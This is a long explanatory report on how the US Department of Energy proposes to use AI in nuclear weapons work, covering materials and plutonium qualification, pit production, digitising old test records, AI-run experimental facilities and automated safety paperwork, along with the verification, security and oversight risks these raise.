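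The arms-control case against fielding new warheads quickly rests partly on how rivals would respond. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, points out that the executive order presents Genesis as a race for technological dominance. If the United States can field a new warhead in four years, Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for weapons that do not exist yet, and they may decide to build more of their own. Budil counts this uncertainty as a benefit because it makes an attack look riskier, but it could well do that and still encourage a rival to expand its arsenal.

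A faster programme also leaves analysts less time to correct mistakes and diplomats less time to negotiate. Mason's own history includes an example from the 1950s, when the United States rushed to field a nuclear air-defence rocket because it believed the Soviet Union had gained an advantage in bombers. The intelligence later proved faulty. New designs may also increase the pressure to test, especially if they differ greatly from the warheads the United States tested before 1992.

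Faster production could in principle support a smaller arsenal, but NNSA's 2026 plans do not make that exchange. A country that can build warheads quickly may need fewer in reserve, and Budil suggests that the ability to build can deter rivals without deploying new systems. Williams, however, asked Congress for new designs and greater production capacity together.

Elected officials would still decide whether to pursue a new weapon. By law, NNSA must ask Congress for authorisation and money before it starts to design a new or modified warhead, although it can do some early research on components first. The President must then approve production. If the twin worked as DOE hopes, it would shorten the time between those two decisions, giving Congress less time to reconsider a weapon before the plants were ready to make it.

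## Finding and approving materials for warheads

Engineers can finish a warhead design and still wait years for approval to use the materials in it. The NNSA challenge "Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence", which Scientific American left out of its seven, is meant to shorten that wait. The Department of Energy (DOE) wants one digital workflow to carry each material, whether nuclear (such as plutonium) or non-nuclear, "from initial formulation to final production".

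NNSA sometimes has to change a material or the way it is made. It has given up some old production processes because they were unsafe and has not used others for more than 30 years, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. It is also trying to restore its supply of high-purity depleted uranium before the stock runs out. So even a faithful copy of an old warhead may contain materials that need new approval. DOE also wants new materials to "meet evolving military requirements", not only to replace those in old warheads.

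### What qualification involves

Qualification means showing that a material, made in a particular way, will do its job in a warhead. Suppose a company stops making the foam that cushions a box of electronics, and another offers one that looks identical. Engineers would measure its density and stiffness, check that every batch matches, and shake, heat and chill it. They would also store it beside the metals and plastics it will touch, to see whether it gives off a vapour that slowly corrodes them. If the new supplier later changed its machines, the engineers might have to repeat some of this work.

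Engineers must also predict how the foam will behave after thirty years in a sealed weapon. They usually warm samples to make them age faster, but the heat must speed up the same changes that would happen at ordinary temperatures, or the predicted lifetime will be wrong. They therefore test at several temperatures and, where they can, compare the results with parts from old weapons. These tests can take months or years, even if a computer chose the foam quickly.

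DOE's budget documents describe a new process for making uranium parts at the Y-12 plant. In July 2017 a review team agreed unanimously that the process had reached step seven on the nine-step readiness scale, which requires a full-scale prototype to work in realistic conditions. The team's checks included the parts' dimensions, internal soundness and purity. It concluded only that there was "a path for certification", and NNSA was still planning environmental, ageing and compatibility tests for fiscal year 2026.

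Testing probably did not take all of that time. The process is meant for Y-12's new uranium building, which Williams expects to be finished in 2027, so NNSA had little reason to hurry. Still, the example shows how much work can remain after experts agree that a process works.

### From simulation to approval file

DOE's workflow would begin with physics simulations on supercomputers. In the foam example, software might predict the properties of several thousand recipes and discard all but fifty. A robotic laboratory would make and test those fifty. Software would then correct the model wherever its predictions differed from the measurements, and use it to choose the next batch.

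Once a foam looked good enough, sensors on the production line would detect anything unusual and adjust the process as the foam was made. Software would then assemble the test results into a "risk-based qualification package" that several sites could use to jointly approve the material. DOE doesn't define "risk-based", but engineers generally use the term for matching the amount of testing to the harm a failure could cause.

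The largest time savings are likely to come early in the process, because people can make and test only a few candidates at a time. DOE describes a similar loop in its challenge on civilian materials. Assembling the file automatically should also save time, and could make it easier to trace each figure to a measurement. Someone would still have to decide whether the file contained the right tests.

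### Plutonium purification in days

The most specific proposal in the challenge is about purifying plutonium. NNSA makes new pits from plutonium recovered from old ones, and workers have to purify the metal first. DOE wants AI agents to "invent and test new plutonium purification methods" and pass "only the best options to scientists for review". DOE says this would cut a development process that takes months to "just days".

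Scientists would review the results, but only for the methods the agents had shortlisted. A good method would have to balance purity against cost, waste and the radiation dose to workers, and DOE doesn't explain how the agents should weigh these. If the agents' model underestimated one kind of waste, every shortlisted method might produce too much of it, and the reviewers would have no other methods to compare them with. A simple precaution would be to show the scientists a random sample of the rejected methods as well.

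It is also unclear whether "test" means a simulation or an experiment with real plutonium. Agents could plausibly run many simulations in a few days. Experiments need sealed gloveboxes and trained staff, which Los Alamos also needs to make pits. In either case, the promised timeline of days covers only developing a method, which a plant would then have to qualify before using it for warheads.

DOE cites no demonstration of the agents or of the wider loop in the challenge, so its figure is best read as a goal. An internal NNSA target is much more modest. On 11 February 2026, the day before DOE published the challenges, David Beck sent the weapons sites a memo of objectives for the end of 2028. One was to use modelling, simulation and AI to cut weapon design time by at least 30%, as Salem reported in *NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity* (2026). Designing a whole weapon is a far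 bigger job than developing one purification method, so both figures could be right. But 30% is probably the better guide to what NNSA expects from AI across a weapon programme.

The memo became public through the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico advocacy group that opposes pit production at the laboratory. Williams later told Congress that NNSA had issued "Transformation Objectives". In the memo, Beck also wants the Savannah River Site to demonstrate new approaches to plutonium processing, so the agents would be working on an existing NNSA priority.

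Congress may soon learn more about what the AI tools can do. The Senate Armed Services Committee has told NNSA to brief lawmakers on its use of AI in weapons design and stockpile stewardship, and asked GAO to review NNSA's digital engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Why NNSA wants plutonium pits quickly

The United States lost its main plutonium pit factory, Rocky Flats in Colorado, after an FBI raid in 1989. Physics Today's *Despite unknowns, NNSA plunges ahead on plutonium pits* (2023), citing a GAO study, reported that NNSA then scrapped four plans for new pit factories in two decades. NNSA and some members of Congress are now considering making far more than the planned 80 pits a year.

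| Where the figure appears | Los Alamos | Savannah River | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| National policy | 30 a year | 50 a year | 80 a year, as close to 2030 as possible |
| Beck's memo, February 2026 | At least 60 a year | Supports Los Alamos until its own plant is ready | No figure |
| Williams's testimony, April 2026 | 30 a year, then more than 60 | Supports Los Alamos in the near term | No figure |
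| NNSA's draft environmental study, April 2026 | Up to 80 a year | Up to 125 a year | Up to 205 a year |
| House committee's defence bill, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | At least 180 a year by 2050 |

NNSA asked for $4.9 billion for this work in fiscal year 2027, up from $3.4 billion the year before, according to Liang. The environmental study examines the higher numbers but does not adopt them.

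The memo also mentions "production of 100 pits", without making clear whether this is a yearly rate or a total. Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, took it as a yearly capacity. A total is more likely, because Williams spoke of producing at least 100 pits by the end of 2028 and gave the yearly rates separately. Energy Secretary Chris Wright likewise described 100 as a goal for this administration, according to the headline of Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*.

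Even a total of 100 would require a steep rise. Los Alamos's pit output is classified, but the Los Alamos Study Group puts it at one for 2025 and says the law requires 30 in 2026. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said in January that the laboratory was ahead of schedule to reach 30 a year by 2028. In May Beck said the number of pits made at Los Alamos would triple by the end of the year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Murray questions pit master schedule* (2026). That would mean three pits if Beck was counting from one in 2025.

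GAO expects the Savannah River plant to be finished in September 2035. Williams told senators in May that "$20 billion is not an acceptable number" for the project and that NNSA would seek new bids for the contract to run the site, as Salem reported in *NNSA’s Williams expresses disappointment in SRPPF* (2026). Five months later, NNSA set the official cost of the main building alone at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

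A better way to purify plutonium would do little about the causes of these delays. At Los Alamos, GAO blamed difficulties in buying gloveboxes and a decision to prioritize making the first W87-1 pit over installing equipment. Across NNSA's large construction projects, GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that weak management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and rising prices were often to blame. Faster purification could help more once the production lines are running, if it lets workers get more usable metal from the same rooms.

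The need for so many pits is disputed. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in 2006 that most pits would last at least 100 years. The pits in the stockpile are now roughly 37 to 48 years old. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) describe JASON's latest study, which NNSA at first withheld and then released as a three-page summary. The study found that plutonium is ageing slowly and poses no imminent risk to the existing stockpile. Spaulding and Asplund conclude that the government is rushing to make pits for new warheads, and that this could set off an arms race.

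JASON still recommends restoring the ability to make pits. In 2019 it wanted this done "as expeditiously as possible", and in its latest study it says new pits may be needed if an ageing problem appears. NNSA has also fallen behind on experiments that would help measure the effects of ageing. Since a pit factory takes well over a decade to plan and build, waiting for a problem would be risky. This is a good argument for having a working production line, but it does not explain why the country would need 205 pits a year.

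### Whether fewer tests can be safe

DOE says spotting and correcting faults during production would "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing" and make materials safer and more reliable. Under Beck's memo, NNSA would take a similar approach to pits, approving them because qualified staff made them with qualified equipment and processes, "rather than each pit being independently evaluated and qualified".

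Engineers have a sound statistical reason to judge parts partly by how they were made. Some tests destroy the part, so engineers can test only a sample. If they test *n* randomly chosen parts and none fails, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing in this way that fewer than 1% of parts are defective would mean destroying about 300 good ones, which is ten years of production at 30 pits a year. Careful records of how workers made each part can therefore provide evidence that sampling cannot.

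The shortage of parts also makes it hard to trust the process at first. A factory that has made a million identical bolts has a long record showing that its process is stable. Los Alamos has only just begun making pits again, and Beck wants it to qualify a pit design that is easier to manufacture, or another type of pit, by the end of 2028. It would make sense to keep checking every pit until the production line has its own record, and then drop any checks that have found no problems.

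Sensors also detect only what they measure. If the replacement foam gave off a corrosive vapour, a production line that monitored only temperature and density would pass every batch. Engineers would find the problem only by storing the foam beside other parts for a long time, a slow test that managers under time pressure would most want to skip. Mistakes can lose more time than skipping tests saves, as happened with the faulty commercial part that delayed two warhead programmes.

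In DOE's workflow, the same connected system would choose a material, direct the tests, correct the model and write the approval file. A mistaken assumption could pass through every stage and look well supported at the end. DOE promises to do this "without sacrificing safety or oversight", but describes no check from outside the system.

NNSA can be fairly loose about what counts as an independent check. DOE calls the 2017 team at Y-12 independent, although the plant's chief scientist led it and some of its members worked there. Others came from Livermore, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. There are practical reasons for this, since few people have both the expertise and the security clearance, and the weapon designers from Livermore and Los Alamos had their own interest in getting sound parts. Checks on an AI system would need to be more independent. People who did not build the system should choose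 some of the physical tests, and the system should record its predictions before it receives the results.

Checks like these would take time, but JASON's findings on ageing pits suggest that NNSA has time. The pressure to test less comes mainly from the dates officials have set for new warheads.

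## Old weapons-test records and new weapons experiments

Engineers can shake, heat and store a warhead's parts, but they no longer explode whole warheads to see whether they work. Two NNSA challenges concern the evidence they use instead. "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research" would turn old records into data computers can use. "Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities" would help scientists run more experiments and learn more from each one.

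### Why the old tests still matter

In *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), Joseph Martz, a Los Alamos engineer who started work in the testing era, calls nuclear testing "the world's biggest shortcut". Designers did not need to understand every detail of a weapon, because they could detonate it and find out.

Physicists use the old tests to check their computer codes. They enter the details of a device that exploded decades ago, simulate the explosion, and compare the result with what the instruments recorded. If a code reproduces many different tests, physicists have better reason to trust its predictions about an ageing part. Modern experiments can check pieces of the calculation, such as how plutonium moves when explosives compress it, but only the old tests provide full-scale data on all the pieces working together. Most of the old tests took place in Nevada. Los Alamos National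 Laboratory's *The Nevada issue* (2025) counts 928 there.

The old tests are an imperfect check. Physicists can adjust a code until it matches a particular test, but that match is then weak evidence that the code can predict anything else. The tested devices were also younger than the oldest warheads are today.

Under the policy of stockpile stewardship, the United States still maintains its warheads without nuclear explosive tests, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026). But the policy's future has become less certain. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In April 2026 Williams told Congress that, according to the State Department, China had carried out explosive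 tests and tried to hide them. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of both houses asked officials about US testing policy that spring, and the Senate Armed Services Committee requested a briefing on readiness for explosive tests.

Better records and experiments would weaken the technical case for resuming nuclear testing, but they would have less effect on the political case, which depends on what other countries do.

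### An archive on paper and film

The largest collection that Los Alamos has described is in its National Security Research Center, a classified library that opened in 2019 and holds tens of millions of items. The collection includes measurements from nuclear tests, reports from before and after each one, engineering drawings, notebooks and manuals for old computer codes. Most of the test records predate ordinary digital storage, so they are on paper, microfilm, photographs, film and tape. Los Alamos gathered them over decades from small libraries around the laboratory, some of which were barely catalogued.

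Rizwan Ali, then the centre's director, reported in a 2021 slide presentation, *Digitization Overview*, that the laboratory had digitised less than 10% of the physical collection and that most of the material had no copy elsewhere in the weapons complex. New equipment and more staff made some of the work much faster.

| Task | Amount | Time needed at the old rate | Time needed with new equipment and staff |
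|---|---|---|---|
| Scan microfilm | 30,000 rolls | 2,000 years | 16 years |
| Scan microfiche | 200,000 sheets | 93 years | 19 years |
| Digitise video | 10,000 tapes | 8 years | 5 years |
| Scan paper | 40,000 boxes | 760 years | No estimate |
| Catalogue one collection already digitised | 2.4 million files | 412 years | No estimate |

Los Alamos made these gains in scanning without help from Genesis, mostly by buying machines and hiring people. In a pilot project, its newest scanner saved 36 hours of staff time on six boxes. At that rate, it would save about 240,000 hours on all 40,000 boxes, or more than a century of full-time work for one person.

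AI is most useful for cataloguing. A scan is only an image until someone records its contents, which took Ali's staff 10 to 30 minutes per document. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, an AI search tool that Los Alamos built for this problem. Its developers first interviewed weapons experts and mapped how the main concepts relate. Early text-recognition software misread many pages, so Terrier filed them under the wrong subjects. The team has since rescanned documents with better software and used language models to summarise them and pick out keywords, which experts can review. Researchers can now put questions to a chatbot that searches more than two million classified documents and returns results from them instead of composing a general answer.

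Terrier is good evidence that the search part of the challenge is feasible. It also means that Genesis would be expanding work already under way. Herbert Lin told Scientific American that the records "no doubt" contain interesting material that nobody has found yet.

The records are also useful for manufacturing. The Rocky Flats plant documented in detail how it made thousands of plutonium pits, and Los Alamos consults those files now that it is making pits again. Most of the people who wrote the older records have left, and more than half of the laboratory's current staff have worked there for less than five years. A search tool can help new staff find what their predecessors wrote down, but not the techniques they never recorded.

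### From a scan to a simulation

The Department of Energy (DOE) wants software that would make old reports and drawings searchable and turn them into "simulation-ready datasets". For example, if the archive contained a 1960s report on a steel shipping container that engineers dropped onto concrete, staff would decide whether the report was valuable enough to process early, then scan it. Text-recognition software would read the typing, image software would read the photographs and graphs, and a third program would extract the drop height, steel thickness and dent depth.

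The next steps are harder. Software would infer the container's three-dimensional shape from flat drawings and divide it into the small cells a simulation needs, a step called meshing. It would also link the model to the real drop's result. An engineer could then simulate the fall and compare the predicted dent with the measured one.

Old drawings may leave out a dimension that everyone in the workshop knew, or show a part as it was before a late change. The software would have to fill such gaps with an estimate. DOE cites no demonstration of this step, though it expects AI to cut manual cataloguing effort by a factor of ten.

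The software could also misread many characters. Los Alamos's 40,000 boxes hold about 80 million pages. If a page has 2,000 characters and the software reads 99.9% of them correctly, it will make two mistakes a page, or 160 million in all. Most would be harmless misspellings, but a misplaced decimal point in a table of measurements might matter, and an automatic check would catch it only if the wrong number looked implausible.

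A subtler error could make a simulation look more accurate than it is. If the drawing of the container gave no thickness for the lid, the software could try several values and keep the one that reproduced the measured dent. The simulation would then match the test only because the thickness had been chosen to make it match. The risk is real because DOE wants to cross-reference the reconstructed data with historic test results. The archive could reduce it by labelling every value as measured, copied or inferred, and by hiding the test result from the software until the reconstruction was finished. DOE asks for quality checks and lasting standards for labelling data, but does not mention either precaution.

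### What Livermore found in the old films

The best evidence for re-examining old records comes from films of the 210 atmospheric nuclear tests that the United States conducted between 1945 and 1962. Scientific American's *Blasts from the Past* describes cameras that took 2,400 frames a second and produced roughly 10,000 films. Decades later the film was decomposing. Greg Spriggs, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, led a team to find and scan the reels and measure the explosions again. By March 2017 the team had found about 6,500 films, scanned 4,200 and reanalysed only 400 to 500.

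Some of the original figures for the energy of the explosions turned out to be wrong by 20% to 30%, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported. A formula by the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor shows how easily that can happen. In simplified form, the energy *E* of the explosion depends on the density of the air *ρ*, the radius of the fireball *R* and the time since detonation *t*:

*E* ≈ *ρR*⁵ / *t*²

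Because the calculation raises the fireball's radius to the fifth power, an analyst who measures the radius 4% too large will overestimate the explosion's energy by about 22%. Analysts in the 1950s measured the fireballs by eye, but software can find the edge in every frame.

Physicists had been checking their simulations against the mid-century readings, so correcting those readings gave them a better standard for judging their codes. The corrections were possible only because someone had kept the films. Software working from the published numbers alone would have preserved the mistakes. Correcting AI reconstructions will likewise depend on keeping the original pages, which future researchers will want to compare with them.

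The films also support DOE's claim about preservation. The earliest test footage is on highly flammable nitrate film, which archivists had to find and rescue, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Newly Digitized Nitrate Reels Show Earliest Days of Nuclear Testing* (2024). Ali considered videotape the fastest-deteriorating part of the Los Alamos collection. Saving these materials is worthwhile whatever one thinks of new warheads, though it depends more on scanners and trained staff than on AI.

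DOE also says the records could inform treaty verification but does not explain how. The film project suggests one way. According to WBGO (2017), analysts now use, for nuclear forensics, relationships that Spriggs's team found in the film data. Treaty inspectors could similarly compare a suspicious event with more accurate records of past explosions. DOE also promises more "transparency and accountability" but proposes no declassification programme, whereas Livermore declassified about 750 of its films. An archive that only cleared staff can search would be useful in making weapons work more transparent to the people doing it, but not to the public.

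### Where scientists experiment now

New experiments provide the evidence that the archive lacks, especially on ageing plutonium and new manufacturing methods. The experimental challenge refers to NNSA's busy facilities without naming any. Several of the most important are at Los Alamos, Livermore and the Nevada site.

| Facility | What scientists study | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT), Los Alamos | How mock warhead parts move when explosives compress them | Operating |
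| National Ignition Facility (NIF), Livermore | Fusion, and materials at extreme temperatures and pressures | Operating |
| Cygnus, Nevada | X-ray images of plutonium compressed by explosives | Operating |
| ZEUS, Nevada | How close compressed plutonium comes to a chain reaction | Due within the next few years |
| Scorpius, Nevada | The late stage of a plutonium implosion | Due in the early 2030s |

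DARHT has two electron accelerators at right angles to each other. They produce X-ray pulses, which scientists use to photograph an implosion inside a steel vessel from two directions. In DARHT's hydrodynamic tests, scientists replace the plutonium with another metal. The tests are called hydrodynamic because the heat makes the metal flow like water.

NIF fires lasers at a capsule of fusion fuel about a millimetre across. Williams told Congress that its record is 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy. Researchers hope to use such reactions in power stations, but NNSA pays for the facility because it can recreate some conditions of a nuclear explosion. AFCEA reported that in one shot Livermore exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to a pulse of fusion neutrons for the first time.

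The Nevada test beds for subcritical experiments, which use real plutonium, are nearly 1,000 feet underground. After each experiment, workers permanently seal the used vessel at the end of a tunnel. Gibson reports that Los Alamos already has subcritical experiments scheduled into 2032.

A subcritical experiment can take more than five years to prepare, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Chronology of a subcrit* (2025). One DARHT test, number 3681, took eight years. The pandemic delayed it, staff left, engineers changed the design, and there were problems making and assembling the parts. The team also lost an accelerator cell, and a camera showed signs of failing. Software might have detected the equipment faults earlier and rescheduled work around them, but it could have done little about the pandemic and probably little about the manufacturing problems.

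### A "facility operating system"

DOE's proposed remedy is an AI "facility operating system" for planning experiments, running them and interpreting the results. In a hypothetical week at an X-ray facility, an AI agent detects that a test vessel will arrive three days late. It looks for another experiment whose parts, staff and safety approvals are ready and proposes swapping the two. During preparation, it compares the machine's readings with a digital twin and warns that one component is drifting out of range. After the experiment, it combines the images with simulations to estimate what happened and suggests what to test next.

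DOE also wants the system to steer experiments "in real time". The crucial part of a subcritical experiment lasts a few microseconds, so nobody can redirect it once the explosives fire. Most of the steering would therefore consist of tuning the accelerator or laser beforehand, deciding whether to go ahead, and choosing the next shot. DOE asks for "transparent approval gates", which would let people stop the process at set points, and for records that auditors can inspect.

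The most ambitious goal is for each shot to yield "maximum information". Statisticians have a measure for this, called expected information gain:

expected gain = uncertainty before the experiment − average uncertainty expected afterwards

Suppose scientists have two equally plausible models of how a metal deforms. If both predict a dent of five millimetres, the experiment cannot help to choose between them, and the expected information gain is zero. If one predicts five millimetres and the other nine, an accurate measurement will distinguish between them, and the gain is one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. An AI planner could calculate the expected gain for thousands of possible experiments and recommend those that offer the most information for the money.

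If both models are wrong in the same way, this method will assign no value to the experiment that would expose the mistake. Facilities should therefore reserve some shots for conditions where the models agree but their predictions haven't been tested. This would matter most for new designs, which may require the codes to make predictions outside the range of the old tests.

### AI experiments so far

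Scientists at the weapons laboratories have already tried parts of this system. The best-known result is a Livermore team's forecast for the December 2022 shot at NIF that first achieved ignition. Before the shot, the team combined simulations, deep learning and data from earlier shots to estimate its chance of success. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, describes the method. Gizmodo gives the model's estimate as 74%, while Imperial College London says the forecast a week before the shot was around 50%. The shot released 3.15 megajoules from about 2.1 megajoules of laser light.

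Either figure would have helped people decide whether to use a scarce shot. But one success is weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate, because a success is only about 1.5 times as likely if the true chance is 74% as it is if the true chance is 50%. To test the probabilities, Livermore would need to compare many forecasts with their results, and NIF can run only a couple of dozen ignition experiments a year.

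AI agents have also done much of the design work for a fusion target in simulation. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025), by researchers at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, describes a group of agents that take a goal written in ordinary language. They run a physics code, build a fast surrogate model from the results, and adjust the fuel capsule design until the simulation reaches ignition. This is close to the planning loop DOE wants, but the agents did not have to deal with late parts, faulty cameras or a real capsule that differed from the simulated one.

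A less successful project at DARHT may better show what the facilities need. In *Utilizing Machine Learning to Automate Linear Induction Accelerator Beam Tuning*, Clayton, Gilyard and colleagues tried to use unusual patterns in old data from one of the two accelerators to predict when a component would fail, but they did not succeed. To learn the warning signs, the software needed examples of shots in which a part had failed, but the operators kept that information in handwritten logbooks, according to the Nevada National Security Site. The researchers could only group similar shots and suggest where to look next.

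The failure is a reason to treat the two challenges together. Even a clever scheduling agent can do little for a facility until someone has digitised its logbooks, and recent maintenance records may be more useful for scheduling than records of famous tests from the 1950s. Los Alamos is making some progress with the data it has. Koglin, Coleman and colleagues describe software that uses more than a decade of DARHT records to detect faults and help tune the electron beams.

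Accelerator tuning is a promising use of AI because a fault can waste scarce experiment time. *Can AI Keep Accelerators in Line?* (McDonald, 2025) describes an accelerator at another laboratory that stopped working during an experiment. The operators tried everything they could think of before calling a former colleague for help. The consequences of a mistake are also easier to limit in tuning than in warhead design, because operators can check the beam before they fire any explosives.

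### More experiments, or fewer

DOE says the system would increase the number of experiments a facility can handle while "cutting the number of costly physical tests required". Both could be true if each question took fewer experiments but scientists investigated more questions. NNSA's plans suggest that the total number of experiments will rise. Russ Olson, who manages Los Alamos's weapons experiments in Nevada, told Gibson that the expansion there is meant to allow subcritical experiments "at a higher cadence", partly because the laboratory is developing new designs. Howard Bender, a group leader at DARHT, attributes some of the growing workload there to the W93, the new submarine warhead.

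The savings are therefore likely to lead to more research rather than less use of the facilities. That can still improve safety by giving engineers more evidence about warheads the country intends to keep anyway. But it makes the experimental challenge part of the effort to produce new weapons as well as a way to maintain old ones.

### Secrets in one place

The Los Alamos library holds the technical notebook of Oscar Seborer, a Soviet spy who worked on the wartime bomb project. A spy with a good search tool could find the most important documents in an afternoon, instead of having to find the right box in a paper archive and copy its contents.

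Weapons laboratories limit this danger with the need-to-know rule, which lets staff with a security clearance see a file only if they need it for their work. Terrier's developers had to build the rule into their search tool, and Bartman names it as one of the project's main obstacles. A digital archive can help security by recording every search and flagging a user who suddenly opens hundreds of unrelated files. But if those controls fail, a single breach can expose many files at once.

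Checking permission for each file may not be enough. A shift rota, a delivery schedule and an equipment order might each be harmless, yet together reveal how fast a plant is working. Security officials call this the mosaic effect. AI systems are good at combining scattered facts, so an answer could be more sensitive than any of its sources. The archive would need to check the classification of the answer as well as the sources.

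DOE has not settled how much to centralise. In February 2026 it called for a "secure centralized archive" of nuclear records. Three months later Dana Grisham, who co-leads the Genesis data team, described a different arrangement for all Genesis data in *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026). Each laboratory or plant would keep control of its own data and connect it to the platform through common rules. The two plans could coexist if the nuclear archive became one of those separately controlled collections. Grisham lists mosaic effects and the difference between human and AI access among the problems still to solve.

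Keeping the records in separate collections would limit what a thief could take from any one of them, but an agent with permission to search them all could combine their contents. Grisham's slides also propose storing the agents' reasoning and results to improve later work. For classified research, those logs could become a second archive of secrets, already sorted by topic, and would need at least as much protection as the original records.

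## Automating safety paperwork at weapons plants

Besides old test reports, NNSA wants AI to read the safety documents that govern its plants today. The goal of the challenge "Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise" is to cut the time staff spend on planning and documentation by over 50%. The Department of Energy (DOE) calls the existing policies "mostly well-intended" but "no longer compatible with the urgency of NNSA's modernization and production mission".

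DOE also argues that slow, fragmented procedures can make plants less safe. This is plausible, because if repairing a ventilation fan takes three months of paperwork, the plant runs with a worn fan in the meantime. But DOE gives no example of a rule that protects nobody, and it complains mainly that the rules don't fit the production schedule.

### How a plant gets permission to operate

Contractors run the weapons plants, and DOE approves their safety arrangements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power reactors, is not involved. The central document is the documented safety analysis. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Documented safety analysis* requires the contractor to describe the building and the work, then systematically identify natural and man-made hazards. Analysts estimate what a fire, spill or earthquake could do and choose controls to prevent the accident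 or limit the harm. A control might be a sprinkler, a limit on how much material a room may hold, or a rule about when work must stop. The analysis must cover ordinary dangers such as chemicals as well as radiation, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires workers to follow the controls.

Much of the analysis comes down to multiplication. To estimate how much dangerous powder would escape in a fire, analysts commonly use this formula:

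amount released = material present × share affected × share that becomes airborne × share small enough to breathe in × share that leaks out

If a room holds 1,000 grams and the four shares are 0.5, 0.001, 0.1 and 0.1, the fire would release 5 milligrams. If someone copies the airborne share as 0.01 instead of 0.001, the result is 50 milligrams. The opposite mistake would make the fire look ten times less dangerous than it is. DOE keeps standard values in a handbook, which it has been revising since 2021.

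The analysis and its controls make up the plant's safety basis, and the contractor must keep it current. Before changing equipment or procedures, staff ask whether the change could make an accident more likely or more harmful, or allow a kind of accident that the analysis does not cover. If so, the change raises an "unreviewed safety question", and the contractor needs the Department of Energy's approval before going ahead, according to the department's *Unreviewed Safety Question Process*.

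When the analysis itself turns out to be inadequate, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unreviewed safety question process* requires the contractor to make the facility safe, notify DOE, and submit an evaluation before lifting any restrictions. A bad AI draft that went unnoticed for a year could therefore stop production for more time than the AI had saved.

Congress added an outside check in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board makes public recommendations, and DOE must respond to them publicly, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The Board cannot cite DOE for violations.

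### What the AI would do

DOE wants language models and AI agents to take over much of the work of reading safety requirements, drafting analyses and other documents, and producing new work plans as conditions in the plant change. They would also set up and run large batches of simulations. For a fire study, an agent might vary the amount of fuel, door positions and fan speeds, and run several thousand cases where an analyst would have time for twenty. More cases could reveal a dangerous combination that nobody had thought to try. But if the agent started with the wrong airborne share, it would repeat the mistake in every case.

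To support this, DOE proposes a digital library of rules that records each document's source, along with tests of the AI's output and access controls. The department promises a "fully auditable record of every search, analysis, and decision".

With that record, staff who discovered that the AI had misread a requirement could find every work plan that relied on the misreading and stop those jobs the same day. Searching paper files might take weeks.

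A good tool could also remind planners of past accidents. In June 2026 a fire broke out in a glovebox at the Los Alamos plutonium building, the fourth preventable one since 2023 by the Board's count. Horwath (2026) reports in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that most gloveboxes there lack the automatic fire suppression they are supposed to have. Software could show whoever plans the next job the reports on earlier fires, but it would not make up for the missing fire suppression.

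DOE sets a target for time but not for accuracy, and it cites no trial of a language model on a nuclear safety analysis. The nearest example at a weapons laboratory is Terrier, the Los Alamos search tool, which at first misread some pages and filed them under the wrong subject. A similar mistake in a work plan could leave someone without the right protective equipment.

The time target could make plans less accurate. Suppose a planner now spends six hours drafting a plan and four checking it. If AI cuts drafting to one hour and checking still takes four, the total falls from ten hours to five, just short of DOE's goal of more than 50%. But people usually find it harder to check a document they did not write. If checking the AI's draft properly takes six hours, the total is seven and the saving is only 30%. A manager who has promised 50% can still meet that target by allowing less time for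 checks.

### An invented work order

Suppose an exhaust fan motor fails in a building where workers handle radioactive powder in gloveboxes. Two fans keep the air pressure in the gloveboxes lower than in the room, so that any leak draws air in instead of pushing powder out. The safety analysis allows the building to run on one fan during repairs if workers first seal all the powder in containers. An AI tool shortens this to "one fan is enough during repairs" and drafts a work plan that lets powder handling continue.

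| Stage | How someone could catch the mistake | How it could get through |
|---|---|---|
| A planner checks the draft | The planner opens the original requirement and sees the condition about containers | The planner reads only the summary |
| Staff decide whether the job needs a safety review | They notice that powder will be in use with one fan running | They treat an identical replacement motor as routine |
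| A shift manager releases the job | The manager compares the plan with the building's operating limits | The manager relies on a checklist that the AI made from the same summary |
| The crew meets before starting | A technician who knows the building asks whether the powder is sealed | The crew is new and assumes that someone has already checked |

In the second stage, plants can skip a full review of changes for routine jobs they have excluded in advance. The Department of Energy's (2022) guide to the process includes an example of building such exclusions into work planning. Excluding the replacement of a motor with an identical one is reasonable, but in this case the danger comes from how people use the building while the motor is missing, so a reviewer who looks only at the motor would find nothing wrong.

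Several checks are much better than one only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose the plant prepares 10,000 plans a year, the AI makes a serious mistake in 1% of them, and each of the four stages catches nine mistakes in ten. About one mistake will get through every hundred years if the stages are independent, but ten will get through every year if everyone relies on the same summary and misses the same mistakes. A real plant would fall somewhere in between, and it could let fewer mistakes through by having at least one reviewer work from the original requirements without seeing the AI's version.

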